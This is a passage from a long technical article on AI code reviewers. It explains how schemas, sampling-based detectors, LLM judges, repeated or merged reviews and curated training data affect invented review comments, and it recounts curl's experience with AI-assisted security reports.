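          "claim": { "type": "string" },
          "line": { "type": ["integer", "null"] },
          "severity": {
            "enum": ["low", "medium", "high", "insufficient_evidence"]
          }
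        },
        "required": ["claim", "line", "severity"]
      }
    },
    "status": { "enum": ["reviewed", "insufficient_evidence"] }
  },
  "required": ["issues", "status"]
}
```

For the spelling correction, the right output is now an empty list with the status "reviewed". Each change to the schema deals with a different fault:

| Change | Fault it removes |
|---|---|
| No minimum length | A comment that exists only to fill the list |
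| Escape value for severity | A guessed severity when the effect depends on code the reviewer hasn't seen |
| Null allowed for the line | A made-up line number for a problem with no line, such as a missing file |
| Separate status | Confusion between "found nothing wrong" and "could not tell" |
| Claim before severity | A severity chosen before the model has stated the problem, if it writes the fields in this order |

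The script that reads the output must change too, or it may treat "insufficient_evidence" as approval.

The new schema no longer forces a model to invent an issue, but the model still can. Most of the open models in Usman's test ignored escape values, and a model that does this may keep guessing. Developers therefore still need to test the reviewer on both harmless and faulty changes.

Even when a schema allows an empty list, the prompt can still push a model to invent findings. One prompt in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for review tools, permits an empty list only if the model is "absolutely certain no bugs exist". It also tells the model to keep doubtful issues, which encourages guessing much as accuracy-only grading does. The prompt in *PROBE* (2026) asks for speculative findings too, but it describes an empty result as acceptable and expected for clean code, and a separate pass then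 checks every finding.

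## 2023 to 2026: detecting review comments that the code does not support

A better schema doesn't stop a reviewer from inventing comments, so teams also look for ways to catch invented comments before developers see them. Some early methods used only the model itself, asking it the same question several times and checking whether its answers disagreed.

### Asking again

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reasoned that a model's answers to the same prompt will largely agree on facts it has learned but differ on details it invents. They had text-davinci-003 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages about people, and annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate.

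For each passage, the researchers drew 20 more at temperature 1. In one version of the method, a model then judges whether each new passage supports a given sentence from the original. The sentence's score is

S = (1/N) · Σ xₙ,

where N is the number of new passages and xₙ is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judgement is unclear. A sentence that only 4 of 20 passages support scores 0.8 and is probably invented. The approach found inaccurate sentences better than methods based on token probabilities, and it works on closed models because it needs only their text.

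Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. The score, semantic entropy, is H = −Σ p · log p, where p is each group's probability. Researchers use the same formula to measure semantic diversity. A simpler version uses each group's share of the answers as p and works about as well.

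Suppose a developer asks a model ten times how `getUserAsync` looks up a user, without showing it the code. Four answers describe a query built by joining strings, three a prepared statement, two a call to another service and one a cache. The entropy of these answers is 1.85 bits, a sign that the model is guessing. If all ten answers described a prepared statement, the entropy would be 0. Low entropy is taken as confidence here, although research on diversity counts it as mode collapse.

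Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. The models were chat-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, so the method can work on chat-tuned models.

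Longer texts need an extra step. When the researchers regenerated sentences from a biography, the new sentence often covered a different subject, such as the person's job instead of their family. They therefore split each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Code reviews would need the same treatment, because one review of the Java diff may mention the log and another the return type, and both can be right. Such differences are useful to a team that merges several reviews. The grouping can also go wrong. In one example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the method measured uncertainty where there was hardly any.

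### Inventions that never change

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If a collapsed model wrongly warns of SQL injection in all sixteen reviews of the Java diff, the warning has an entropy of 0, the same as a correct comment about the missing log entry would have if it appeared in all sixteen.

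In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and errors that vary between samples. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and fifteen sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing. This failure follows largely from the definition, because semantic entropy detects variation in meaning and the researchers selected errors that had none.

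On a set of science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The errors that remain in a stronger model may therefore be harder to detect by sampling. The study doesn't show that chat tuning produced these errors, because all the models were chat-tuned and the researchers left the cause open.

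Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, did compare base and tuned models, using questions from TruthfulQA. Liu, an independent researcher, drew ten answers per question and counted how often all ten fell into one group:

| Model | Questions with a single group of answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, chat-tuned | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% |
| The same model after SFT (Zephyr) | 1.5% |
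| The same model after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters, fully tuned | 0.5% |

When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, their entropy is 0, so a sampling detector can't rank such questions and its AUROC on them is 0.5. The average next-token uncertainty within one answer did slightly better on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. The problem is severe for one model and slight for the others, so a team has to measure it for the model it uses. The figures are rough because the grouping compared pairs of adjacent letters, which reflects wording more than meaning, and because the results for longer answers conflict. In one test on 50 questions, raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions with a single group from 32% to 8%, but another test on 200 questions reported 33.5% at the 200-token limit.

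TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, is also unusually hard for this kind of detector. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on it. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, scored 0.77 to 0.92.

Agreement between answers is a better guide to accuracy in base models than in chat-tuned ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* draws 50 answers to a question and takes the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, this confidence was close to their accuracy, whether the models were small or large. Chat-tuned models were typically overconfident. Reasoning before the answer also made confidence match accuracy less well, sometimes because confidence was too low. On school mathematics, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, even when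 it was only slightly more common than the next. A team therefore can't assume that a review comment has a 90% chance of being true because nine of ten reviews agree on it.

One possible fix is to train models to vary their answers more when they are unsure, as *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes. Its SFT examples give several answers that word the same meaning differently, and its DPO examples favour varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. Semantic entropy ignores wording, so the fix works only if the model's answers also vary more in meaning when it can't answer a question.

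Another check is to ask a different model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe of a second model's internal activity improved detection of these errors, and a larger model from another family seemed to help most. This is more encouraging than the near-identical metaphors that Jiang and colleagues collected from 25 models. Models may give similar answers to open questions without sharing as many factual errors.

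### Twenty-six measures on review comments

None of those tests used code reviews. Liu and colleagues classified 792 review comments by hand, then tried 26 automatic measures on the ones that were clearly invented or clearly sound. Two measures compared a comment with the human reviewer's, and three compared its embedding with the code's. For the other 21, they ran three models over the finished comment and recorded seven scores from each, three for confidence and four for attribution.

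A confidence score averages the model's confidence in each token of the comment. It can use the token's probability, its logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability), or the entropy of the model's probability distribution over all possible tokens at that position. The usual assumption is that confidence is lower when a model invents something.

An attribution score estimates which parts of the input a comment depends on. For input token i and output token t, it is

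A(i, t) = xᵢ · ∂yₜ/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the numerical form of the input token and yₜ is the model's output for token t. The derivative measures how much yₜ would change if xᵢ changed slightly. For each output token, the researchers took the highest A over the input tokens, then averaged these maxima over the comment. They did this for the whole input, for the changed lines alone and for the unchanged lines alone. A fourth score measured dependence on the comment's own earlier words. If the changed lines contribute little to a comment, the model may not have based it on the change.

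In one example, a developer added a third argument, `false`, to a call that already passed `tlsClientConfig` to the function `d.dial`. Qwen2.5 generated a comment saying that the code should pass `tlsClientConfig` to `d.dial`. The scoring model had high confidence in both names because it could copy them from the input. The name `tlsClientConfig` had an attribution score of up to 0.137, while the new argument, the only real change, had 0.009. A check based only on confidence would have accepted the comment, but the attribution scores suggested that the comment had little basis in the change.

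No single measure worked well across all the comments. The best, the average logit from Llama 3.1, had an AUROC of 0.566. A formula that combined several measures reached 0.691, or 0.66 without the two that need a human comment for comparison. In this formula, a higher logit from Llama 3.1 raised the estimated probability that a comment was invented, although the usual assumption is the opposite. The measures' accuracy also depended on which model had written the comment. The average logit from Llama 3.1 reached 0.71 on comments by CCT5, the small specialist model, but fell below 0.5 on those by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

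The combined formula classified 82.7% of the comments correctly, only slightly better than the 81.6% achievable by calling every comment invented, since about 359 of the 440 were. The researchers also fitted the formula to these same comments, so it may do worse on new ones.

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal activity to find invented lines in generated programs, rather than unsupported review comments. The detector substantially outperformed existing methods, including uncertainty scores. A team can't use such a detector with a commercial model that returns only text.

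### A judge that compares the comment with the diff

Unlike these measures, HalluJudge, which Tantithamthavorn and colleagues built for Atlassian, uses a language model to read the comment and the diff. The model looks for evidence in the diff for each claim, then scores the comment from 0 (every claim supported) to 4 (completely unsupported or contradicted), with a short explanation. HalluJudge does not need repeated samples or a human comment for comparison.

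The researchers tested it on 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written about Atlassian's own code. Human annotators had labeled 32 of them (22%) as hallucinations. Two models acted as judges, each with four kinds of prompt. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is high only when both are high.

| Prompt | What it adds | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
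| Direct | Nothing beyond the definition and the scale | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | One example for each score | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Multi-step | A fixed order of checks, such as tracing each claim to a line | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | Separate arguments for and against the comment, a map from claims to lines, and a check of scope | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Averaging the four scores did slightly worse than using the tree of thoughts alone. The paper's summary lists an F1 of 0.85 alongside a cost of $0.009 per check, but the two figures come from different prompts. The direct prompt costs $0.009 with Gemini 3 and has an F1 of 0.82, while the tree of thoughts costs about $0.014. Both are cheap compared with a developer's time.

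The judge's explanations can be good. For the comment that recommended `isPresent()`, the explanation cited the new code's call to `.length()` on the same value. Java's `Optional` has no such method, so the value must be a string. The explanation produced with the longer prompt also included a possible cause of the mistake: the reviewer may have confused the string with the surrounding method's return value, which is an `Optional`.

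The best prompt's recall is also given as 0.85, but that can't be the share of the 32 invented comments it caught, because catching 27 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The scores are probably averages over invented and sound comments together. If so, the share of invented comments caught is unknown. If 0.85 is in effect the share of all comments judged correctly, it should be compared with the 78% that a program would get by accepting every comment.

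The comparison with developers' reactions is weaker still. Of 557 comments that developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 66% had a thumbs-up, compared with 69% of those that Gemini 3 passed with the direct prompt. Gemini 3 passed only 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up, and the reported 67% agreement is the average of 69% and 65%. These figures imply that roughly 62% of the comments it flagged also had a thumbs-up, so filtering out the flagged comments would have removed about 130 that developers had approved. Some of those may have deserved removal, since people approve comments out of politeness or without checking them. But the reactions provide little evidence that the judge can distinguish useful comments from useless ones.

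### True comments that depend on other files

A more basic limit is that a true claim fails the test if it depends on another file. HalluJudge would probably flag the SQL warning even if a reviewer opened the user service and found that `getUserAsync` does build its query by joining strings.

The tree-of-thoughts prompt goes further. Its scope check can count even an accurate statement as a hallucination if it raises an unrelated security concern. That may suit a team that wants reviewers to stick to the change. But this is a judgement about relevance, and a team that records such statements as invented will overestimate how often its reviewer makes things up.

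Restricting the judge to the diff matters most when the reviewer can search the repository, because the judge would remove some of the reviewer's best comments. The reviewer could instead cite a file and line for every claim, and the judge could read those lines as well as the diff. A program can easily catch an invented citation by checking whether the file and line exist.

### When few comments are invented

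How far a team can trust a filter also depends on how many comments are invented in the first place. Let b be the share of comments that are invented, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of sound comments that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

r · b / ( r · b + f · (1 − b) ).

The table applies a hypothetical filter to 100 comments. The filter catches 85% of invented comments and wrongly flags 12% of sound ones. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of HalluJudge. The share of invented comments is first set at about what Liu and colleagues found in small models, then at the share in the Atlassian sample, then at a lower share.

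| Invented comments per 100 | Invented and flagged | Sound but flagged | Share of flags that are right | Inventions among the comments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 38.3 | 6.6 | 85% | 12% |
| 22 | 18.7 | 9.4 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 44% | 2% |

The filter has the same error rates in all three rows, but in the last row it removes more sound comments than invented ones because sound comments far outnumber invented ones there. For 85% of its flags to be correct with that mix of comments, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of sound comments instead of 12%.

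A filter tested on an older reviewer can therefore start to do harm when a team switches to a more accurate reviewer. In the last row, deleting every flagged comment is worthwhile only if an invented comment does at least 1.3 times as much harm as losing a sound one. That may be true of style advice, but probably not of security warnings, where losing one finding can be very harmful. A team can also send flagged comments to a slower, more reliable check instead of deleting them.

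### More code, and running it

Giving the model more of the evidence can make such checks more reliable. *LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the model that writes the review rather than the one that judges it. It extends the diff to the whole surrounding function, up to a length limit, and adds the file's imports, the pull request's title and description, and the commit message. It also retrieves comments that human reviewers made on similar changes, from a store of about 298,000, and gives the model review guidelines.

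In a human evaluation, the comments were correct or at least helpful in 42.2% of cases with GPT-4o and 40.4% with DeepSeek v3, both more than a third higher than for the same models without the additions. Removing any of the three parts (context, past reviews or guidelines) made the comments worse. Crupi and colleagues had found little benefit from filling GPT-4 Turbo's prompt with whole files, so the choice of context may matter more than the amount. The evaluation measured how useful the comments were but not how often they contained invented claims. For the Java diff, the added context would include all of `handle` but not the code of the user service, so the SQL warning would remain unresolved.

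Running the code can settle some claims without a model's opinion. Both Tantithamthavorn and colleagues and Liu and colleagues set such checks aside, on the grounds that a review comment is ordinary language and can't be run. That is true of the comment itself, but many comments predict what the code will do, and a program can test the prediction. Liu and colleagues cite related work by Kang, Milliken and Yoo, who used test execution to identify inaccurate descriptions in comments that models had written for code. For the comments discussed here, the checks could be:

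| Claim | Check | Result that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| `handle` no longer returns the declared type | Compile the project | A type error at that line confirms the claim |
| A failed lookup leaves no log entry | Run a test in which the lookup fails, then read the log | An empty log confirms it |
| The code should call `isPresent()` on the header value | Apply the suggestion and compile | An error on that call refutes it |
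| A user ID can alter the database query | Send an ID containing SQL to a test copy of the system | Other users' records in the reply confirm it |

The last check can confirm the warning but can't refute it. If the attack fails, the service may be safe, or the test may have used the wrong attack. A team that deletes every comment that lacks a working demonstration will have few false alarms, but it will also lose real problems that are hard to reproduce, such as faults that depend on timing.

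A model can also write a bad test, such as one that fails because of a missing import and so proves nothing about the log. The team should check that the test fails for the stated reason and passes once someone fixes the alleged fault. It should also run the test in isolation, since both the change and the test may contain harmful code. Comments about naming, readability or design can't be tested this way, so a person still has to decide whether they are right.

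## 2024 to 2026: getting more real findings from repeated and combined reviews

Filters and tests can remove false comments, but they can't add problems that the reviewer missed. Running the review again is a simple way to find more of them, because a second run usually produces a different list. This seems to contradict research on mode collapse, in which chat-tuned models gave nearly the same answer to an open question every time.

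### Different lists from the same code

Models' answers vary somewhat between runs even at temperature 0, the least random setting. In *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) gave four models 70 Java commits, which are saved changes to a program. They asked five multiple-choice questions about each commit and repeated every question five times with the same prompt. The table shows the correlation between answers from different runs for four of the questions, where 1 is perfect.

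| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed to write the code | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Experience of the author | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Maintainability of the code | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The two GPT models were least consistent about maintainability, where human experts also agreed least. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic is one possible cause of the variation. The study covers ratings rather than review comments. *VeeReview* (2026) found similar instability when a model scored 19 pull requests three times each. Only five received the same overall score every time.

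Lists of findings can vary much more. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, had two coding agents scan 11 Python web applications. Its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and found that only 46 of Claude Code's 330 and 21 of Codex's 115 were real. Only two of Claude Code's 38 SQL injection findings were correct.

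Semgrep then ran the same prompt three times on three of the applications, looking for places where a user could open someone else's records by changing an ID. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. In the main scan, all ten of Claude Code's findings of this type on that application were real, so the shorter lists probably missed real vulnerabilities. On another application, each run again had unique findings, but all seven findings of this type in the main scan were false. Differences between runs may therefore indicate missed vulnerabilities or invented ones.

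### Variation without breadth

Reviews can vary from run to run and still cover a narrow range of issues. Suppose a model always makes two comments on the Java diff and picks them from the same four: the missing log entry, naming, tests and timeouts. There are six possible pairs, so if the model picks at random, two runs will match only one time in six. Yet even a hundred runs won't mention the return type.

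This would explain how models can repeat themselves on open questions and still produce different reviews. Tuning may narrow the set of points a model draws on, while the points that appear in a particular review vary by chance. Similarly, when Semgrep kept repeating a prompt, the answers differed, but the model "eventually circled back to the same findings". Widening the set would take a different prompt, such as verbalized sampling, or training that preserves diversity.

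If each run has a probability *p* of finding a problem, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a single run finds the problem, is 0.3, at least one of three runs will find it 66% of the time, and at least one of ten will find it 97% of the time. More runs don't help if *p* is zero.

In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. On average, a second run added 32 findings and a third added 18. Three runs produced 76% of everything the ten runs found, and five produced 86%. These percentages show how quickly repeated runs run out of new findings, but not how many vulnerabilities the model misses every time. The researchers also warn that more findings don't necessarily mean proportionally more real vulnerabilities.

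### How CriticGPT chose among 28 critiques

In 2024, OpenAI was already sampling many reviews and selecting the best. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that pointed out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into this code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a scoring model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

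The same scoring model guided a search whenever CriticGPT reviewed code:

1. The software makes CriticGPT start a comment by quoting part of the code, and draws four versions.
2. The scoring model picks the best two.
3. The software makes CriticGPT add another comment to each of the two, again in four versions, and the scoring model picks the best two of the eight.
4. The software repeats step 3 twice, which brings the total to 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
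5. From all 28, the software chooses the critique with the highest value of

score + λ · (number of comments),

where λ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes four comments, two of them doubtful, and scores 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the short critique wins. If λ is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, and the long one wins.

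Raising λ made the critiques more comprehensive but also added nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues tried settings that averaged two to five comments and used four as their standard. They did not know which balance would be best for the people using the critiques.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. But humans invented far fewer problems. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented problems and nitpicks. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

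The programs were short, and both main test sets consisted of code with known bugs. Those sets therefore didn't test the search on correct code, where it still forces at least one comment, as the `minItems` rule in a review schema does.

### Ten reviews merged into one

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler method: run a review tool called PR-Review several times on each pull request, then ask a model to merge the reports, keeping the valid points and discarding the mistaken ones. The test used 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Half contained problems that were raised in the original human review and then fixed by developers, and the other half had no known problems.

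The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper doesn't give the precision of the merged reviews, but their recall and F1 imply about 17.1%. The counts are based on the paper's total of about 950 known problems.

| | One review | Ten reviews merged |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13.9% | 30.4% |
| Precision | 16.9% | about 17.1% |
| F1 | 15.3% | 21.9% |
| Known problems found | about 130 | about 290 |
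| Comments that match no known problem | about 650 | about 1,400 |

Merging more than doubled recall while precision stayed the same, so the number of apparently false comments also more than doubled. Some of these may describe real problems that the human reviewers missed, but many are probably useless. In a sample of 100 false positives from PR-Review with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers attributed 48 to a poor understanding of the surrounding code and 16 to vague feedback. A team that merges reviews therefore still needs to check the individual claims.

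The recall figure also suggests that the model found a narrow range of problems. If every known problem had a 13.9% chance of appearing in each run, ten independent runs would together find 78% of them. The merged reviews contained only 30%. The merging step may have discarded some real findings, but the gap is so large that the model probably had almost no chance of finding many of the other problems, however often it ran.

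Five merged reviews from Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 20.5%, slightly above the 19.4% for one review from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost about a third less. Further runs added little. A single GPT-5 review had a precision of 14.7% and a recall of 35.9%, which was higher than the recall of ten merged Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews. Before paying for repeated reviews, a team should check whether one review from a stronger model would find more.

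### When the same false finding recurs

A team can also merge reviews by keeping only the findings that appear in several runs. This works if real findings recur and false ones differ from run to run. Suppose ten reviews of the Java diff contain three comments each. Eight reviews mention the missing log entry and four mention the return type, the only two real problems. The other 18 comments are false and all different.

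Suppose instead that nine of the reviews give the same false warning about SQL injection. The real findings appear as often as before, and the remaining nine comments are false and all different.

| Findings kept | False findings scatter: precision | Recall | SQL warning recurs: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 10% (2 of 20) | 100% | 17% (2 of 12) | 100% |
| Those in at least 3 reviews | 100% (2 of 2) | 100% | 67% (2 of 3) | 100% |
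| Those in at least 5 reviews | 100% (1 of 1) | 50% | 50% (1 of 2) | 50% |
| Those in at least 9 reviews | nothing kept | 0% | 0% (0 of 1) | 0% |

In both cases, 12 of the 30 comments are real, so a single review has an average precision of 40% and can't show which case applies. Requiring three mentions removes all the false findings when they vary between reviews. But when the SQL warning recurs, no minimum number of mentions can remove it without also removing both real findings, and the strictest rule keeps only the false warning.

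Both patterns appear in experiments by Snyk (2026), another company that sells code scanners. Snyk ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. Of 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

This suggests that recurring findings are more likely to be real, but the comparison was biased towards that conclusion. Snyk used its own scanner as the standard. A finding could match one of the scanner's by vulnerability type alone, whereas findings that didn't match had to name the same file and line to count as recurring.

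Two SQL injection warnings that weren't on Snyk's list each appeared in all 25 runs on its project. One was false, because the function `dbQuery` only printed the query and returned an empty list. The other was probably right, because the code inserted an ID directly into a command that the database then ran. Since both warnings appeared in every run, the only way to tell them apart was to read the code.

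### What a second model adds

Merging reviews from different models should help more than repeating one model if the models miss different problems. In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) analysed about 450 reviews that a software team gathered between April and June 2026. Only 18 of the roughly 185 reviewed items met the conditions for scoring, which included having code reviews from at least two models and a checked list of issues. These 18 items had 154 confirmed issues.

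Of the issues, 87 (56%) were each found by only one model. No model found more than 64% of the confirmed issues in the items it reviewed. GPT-5.5, which had the largest sample, found 66 of 111.

Stone also reports that average coverage rose from 34% with one provider's models to 57% with two. This exaggerates the benefit, because the calculation counts an issue as missed even if the provider's models never reviewed the item containing it. For example, Kimi K2.6 found 47 of the 100 issues in the items it reviewed, but the calculation uses 47 of 154 for its provider. Adding a second provider therefore adds reviews of new items as well as second reviews of the same items.

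The sample is also small, comes from one team and isn't random. Claude helped draft the lists of confirmed issues, although Claude models were among the reviewers. The lists consist mostly of problems the models found, so they omit anything that every model missed. Stone acknowledges these limits and notes that no model reviewed the same code twice. The study therefore can't show whether a second model adds more than a second run of the first.

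Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, provide a larger count. They had six models review 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, added issues that human reviewers had raised, and asked more than 80 engineers to check the results. Of the 1,505 verified issues, this is how many models found each:

| Models that found the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| None (only human reviewers raised it) | 360 |
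| One | 1,027 |
| Two | 107 |
| Three | 11 |

By this count, 90% of the issues found came from only one model. But the paper's later tests suggest much more overlap. Five of the six models reviewed the same pull requests without extra code for context, and each found between 27% and 47% of the 1,505 issues. These shares add up to 182%, so an average of 1.8 models found each issue, compared with 0.85 in the original count. The original count may have included different wordings of one issue as separate issues, or the later scoring may have been more lenient.

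The pull requests weren't a random sample either. The researchers chose them from popular, active projects and required each to have at least two review comments on specific lines, one of which had led to a change in the code. In practice, pull requests that need no comments are common, and a second model can add false alarms to those but no real findings.

Zeng and colleagues found that both running one model repeatedly and combining several models improved F1, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on using different models. A fair test of the two approaches would compare two reviews from one model with one review from each of two models, using the same code and the same number of comments.

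A second model may be more useful for catching false findings that recur. In Tan and colleagues' tests on factual questions, a model from another family seldom repeated an error that the first model made consistently. Snyk's false SQL warning came only from Claude models, so its 25 appearances don't show whether another company's model would have repeated it.

### Cleaner examples for training

Other researchers have tried to improve the comments that review tools learn from. *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (2024) points out that developers generally trained earlier tools on human comments without selecting for quality, so the tools may have learned to write unclear comments.

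In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) cleaned the 176,613 comments in CodeReviewer, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used to train their models. They had a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters rate each comment, then removed 5,895 (about 3%) that it rated irrelevant. The removed comments included "This is gross" and "Need some edit here?"

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduced the first version of the dataset, in which Llama rewrote all the remaining comments to make them clearer, shorter and more polite. This also made them more alike. In the 2026 version, the researchers kept 92,894 good comments as written and had Llama rewrite only the other 77,824. For each rewrite, they showed Llama ten randomly chosen good comments so that the results would vary in style.

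Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that both cleaned datasets improved the comments of models trained on them, and that the second dataset has a more varied vocabulary and style. But they scored the models' comments with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference comment. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, BLEU's ranking of two reviews agreed with human experts less often than chance would predict (kappa −0.35 to −0.41), so the higher scores are weak evidence that the models found more real problems.

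The cleaning also did little to widen the range of issues in the data, because Llama had instructions to preserve each comment's message. About 80% of the original comments concerned refactoring, 19% bugs, and fewer than 1% logging. A model trained on the cleaned comments would still get few examples like the one about the missing log entry.

Rewriting vague comments is also risky because, if a reviewer wrote only that something looked wrong, Llama may have had to guess what the reviewer meant. The researchers rated the rewritten comments for clarity, brevity and politeness, so a comment could score well even if it described a problem that the code doesn't have.

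## 2024 to 2026: what happened in the curl and Linux kernel projects

Researchers usually test reviewers on code with a list of known problems. Maintainers of a real project have to work out for themselves which findings are true, and two open-source projects have published a lot about their experience of this. One is curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks, with about 180,000 lines of code and an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about it in blog posts such as *ignore the slop* (2026). Most of the findings curl receives are security reports about existing code rather than comments on a diff, but they also consist of a location, a claim and a severity. The other project is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where an AI reviewer has commented on proposed changes since March 2026.

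### Invented functions and the end of the bounty

In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept and debugger output. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg found that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. He admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

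Stenberg estimated that about one report in six described a real vulnerability before AI, compared with one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a vulnerability, depending on its severity, and Stenberg thought this explained why people labelled their reports critical. The project asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. curl ended the payments on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) had announced.

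By then, curl had also received good reports from people using AI. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability that it had apparently found with an AI agent. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from it. Some of the other items were false, and many were minor points that the maintainers disagreed with or didn't think worth fixing.

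### The reversal from March 2026

Ending the bounty seemed to make little difference at first. curl had moved its security reports to GitHub at the same time, which turned out to be a mistake. On 1 March it returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without rewards. The reports changed after that. In April, Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI.

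Many of the others described ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), a post from November, puts that share at about 43% for the year. The figures cover slightly different periods, but together they suggest that nearly 60% of reports identified a real fault. By autumn, Stenberg considered invented reports practically gone, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

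True reports take longer to handle than false ones, because someone has to fix the fault and write an advisory. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day. It accepted none in July so that the maintainers could rest. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By mid-November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 for the year. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

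The reports still have faults. They often run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so Stenberg asks reporters to write a short first paragraph themselves. Different people also send detailed reports of the same flaw, and these are so alike that Stenberg takes them as evidence of AI use. People who use the same few models may well be getting the same findings, as Jiang and colleagues' results on open-ended questions would suggest. But an easily found flaw would attract several reports anyway, and Stenberg doesn't say how many duplicates there are.

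Severity is a bigger problem. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) and the posts around it, Stenberg complains of "crazy combos", sequences of options that do make curl misbehave but that nobody is likely to use. The fault is real, so such a report isn't a hallucination, but it still takes the maintainers' time. If they publish it as a vulnerability, security teams around the world have to respond to it.

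### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

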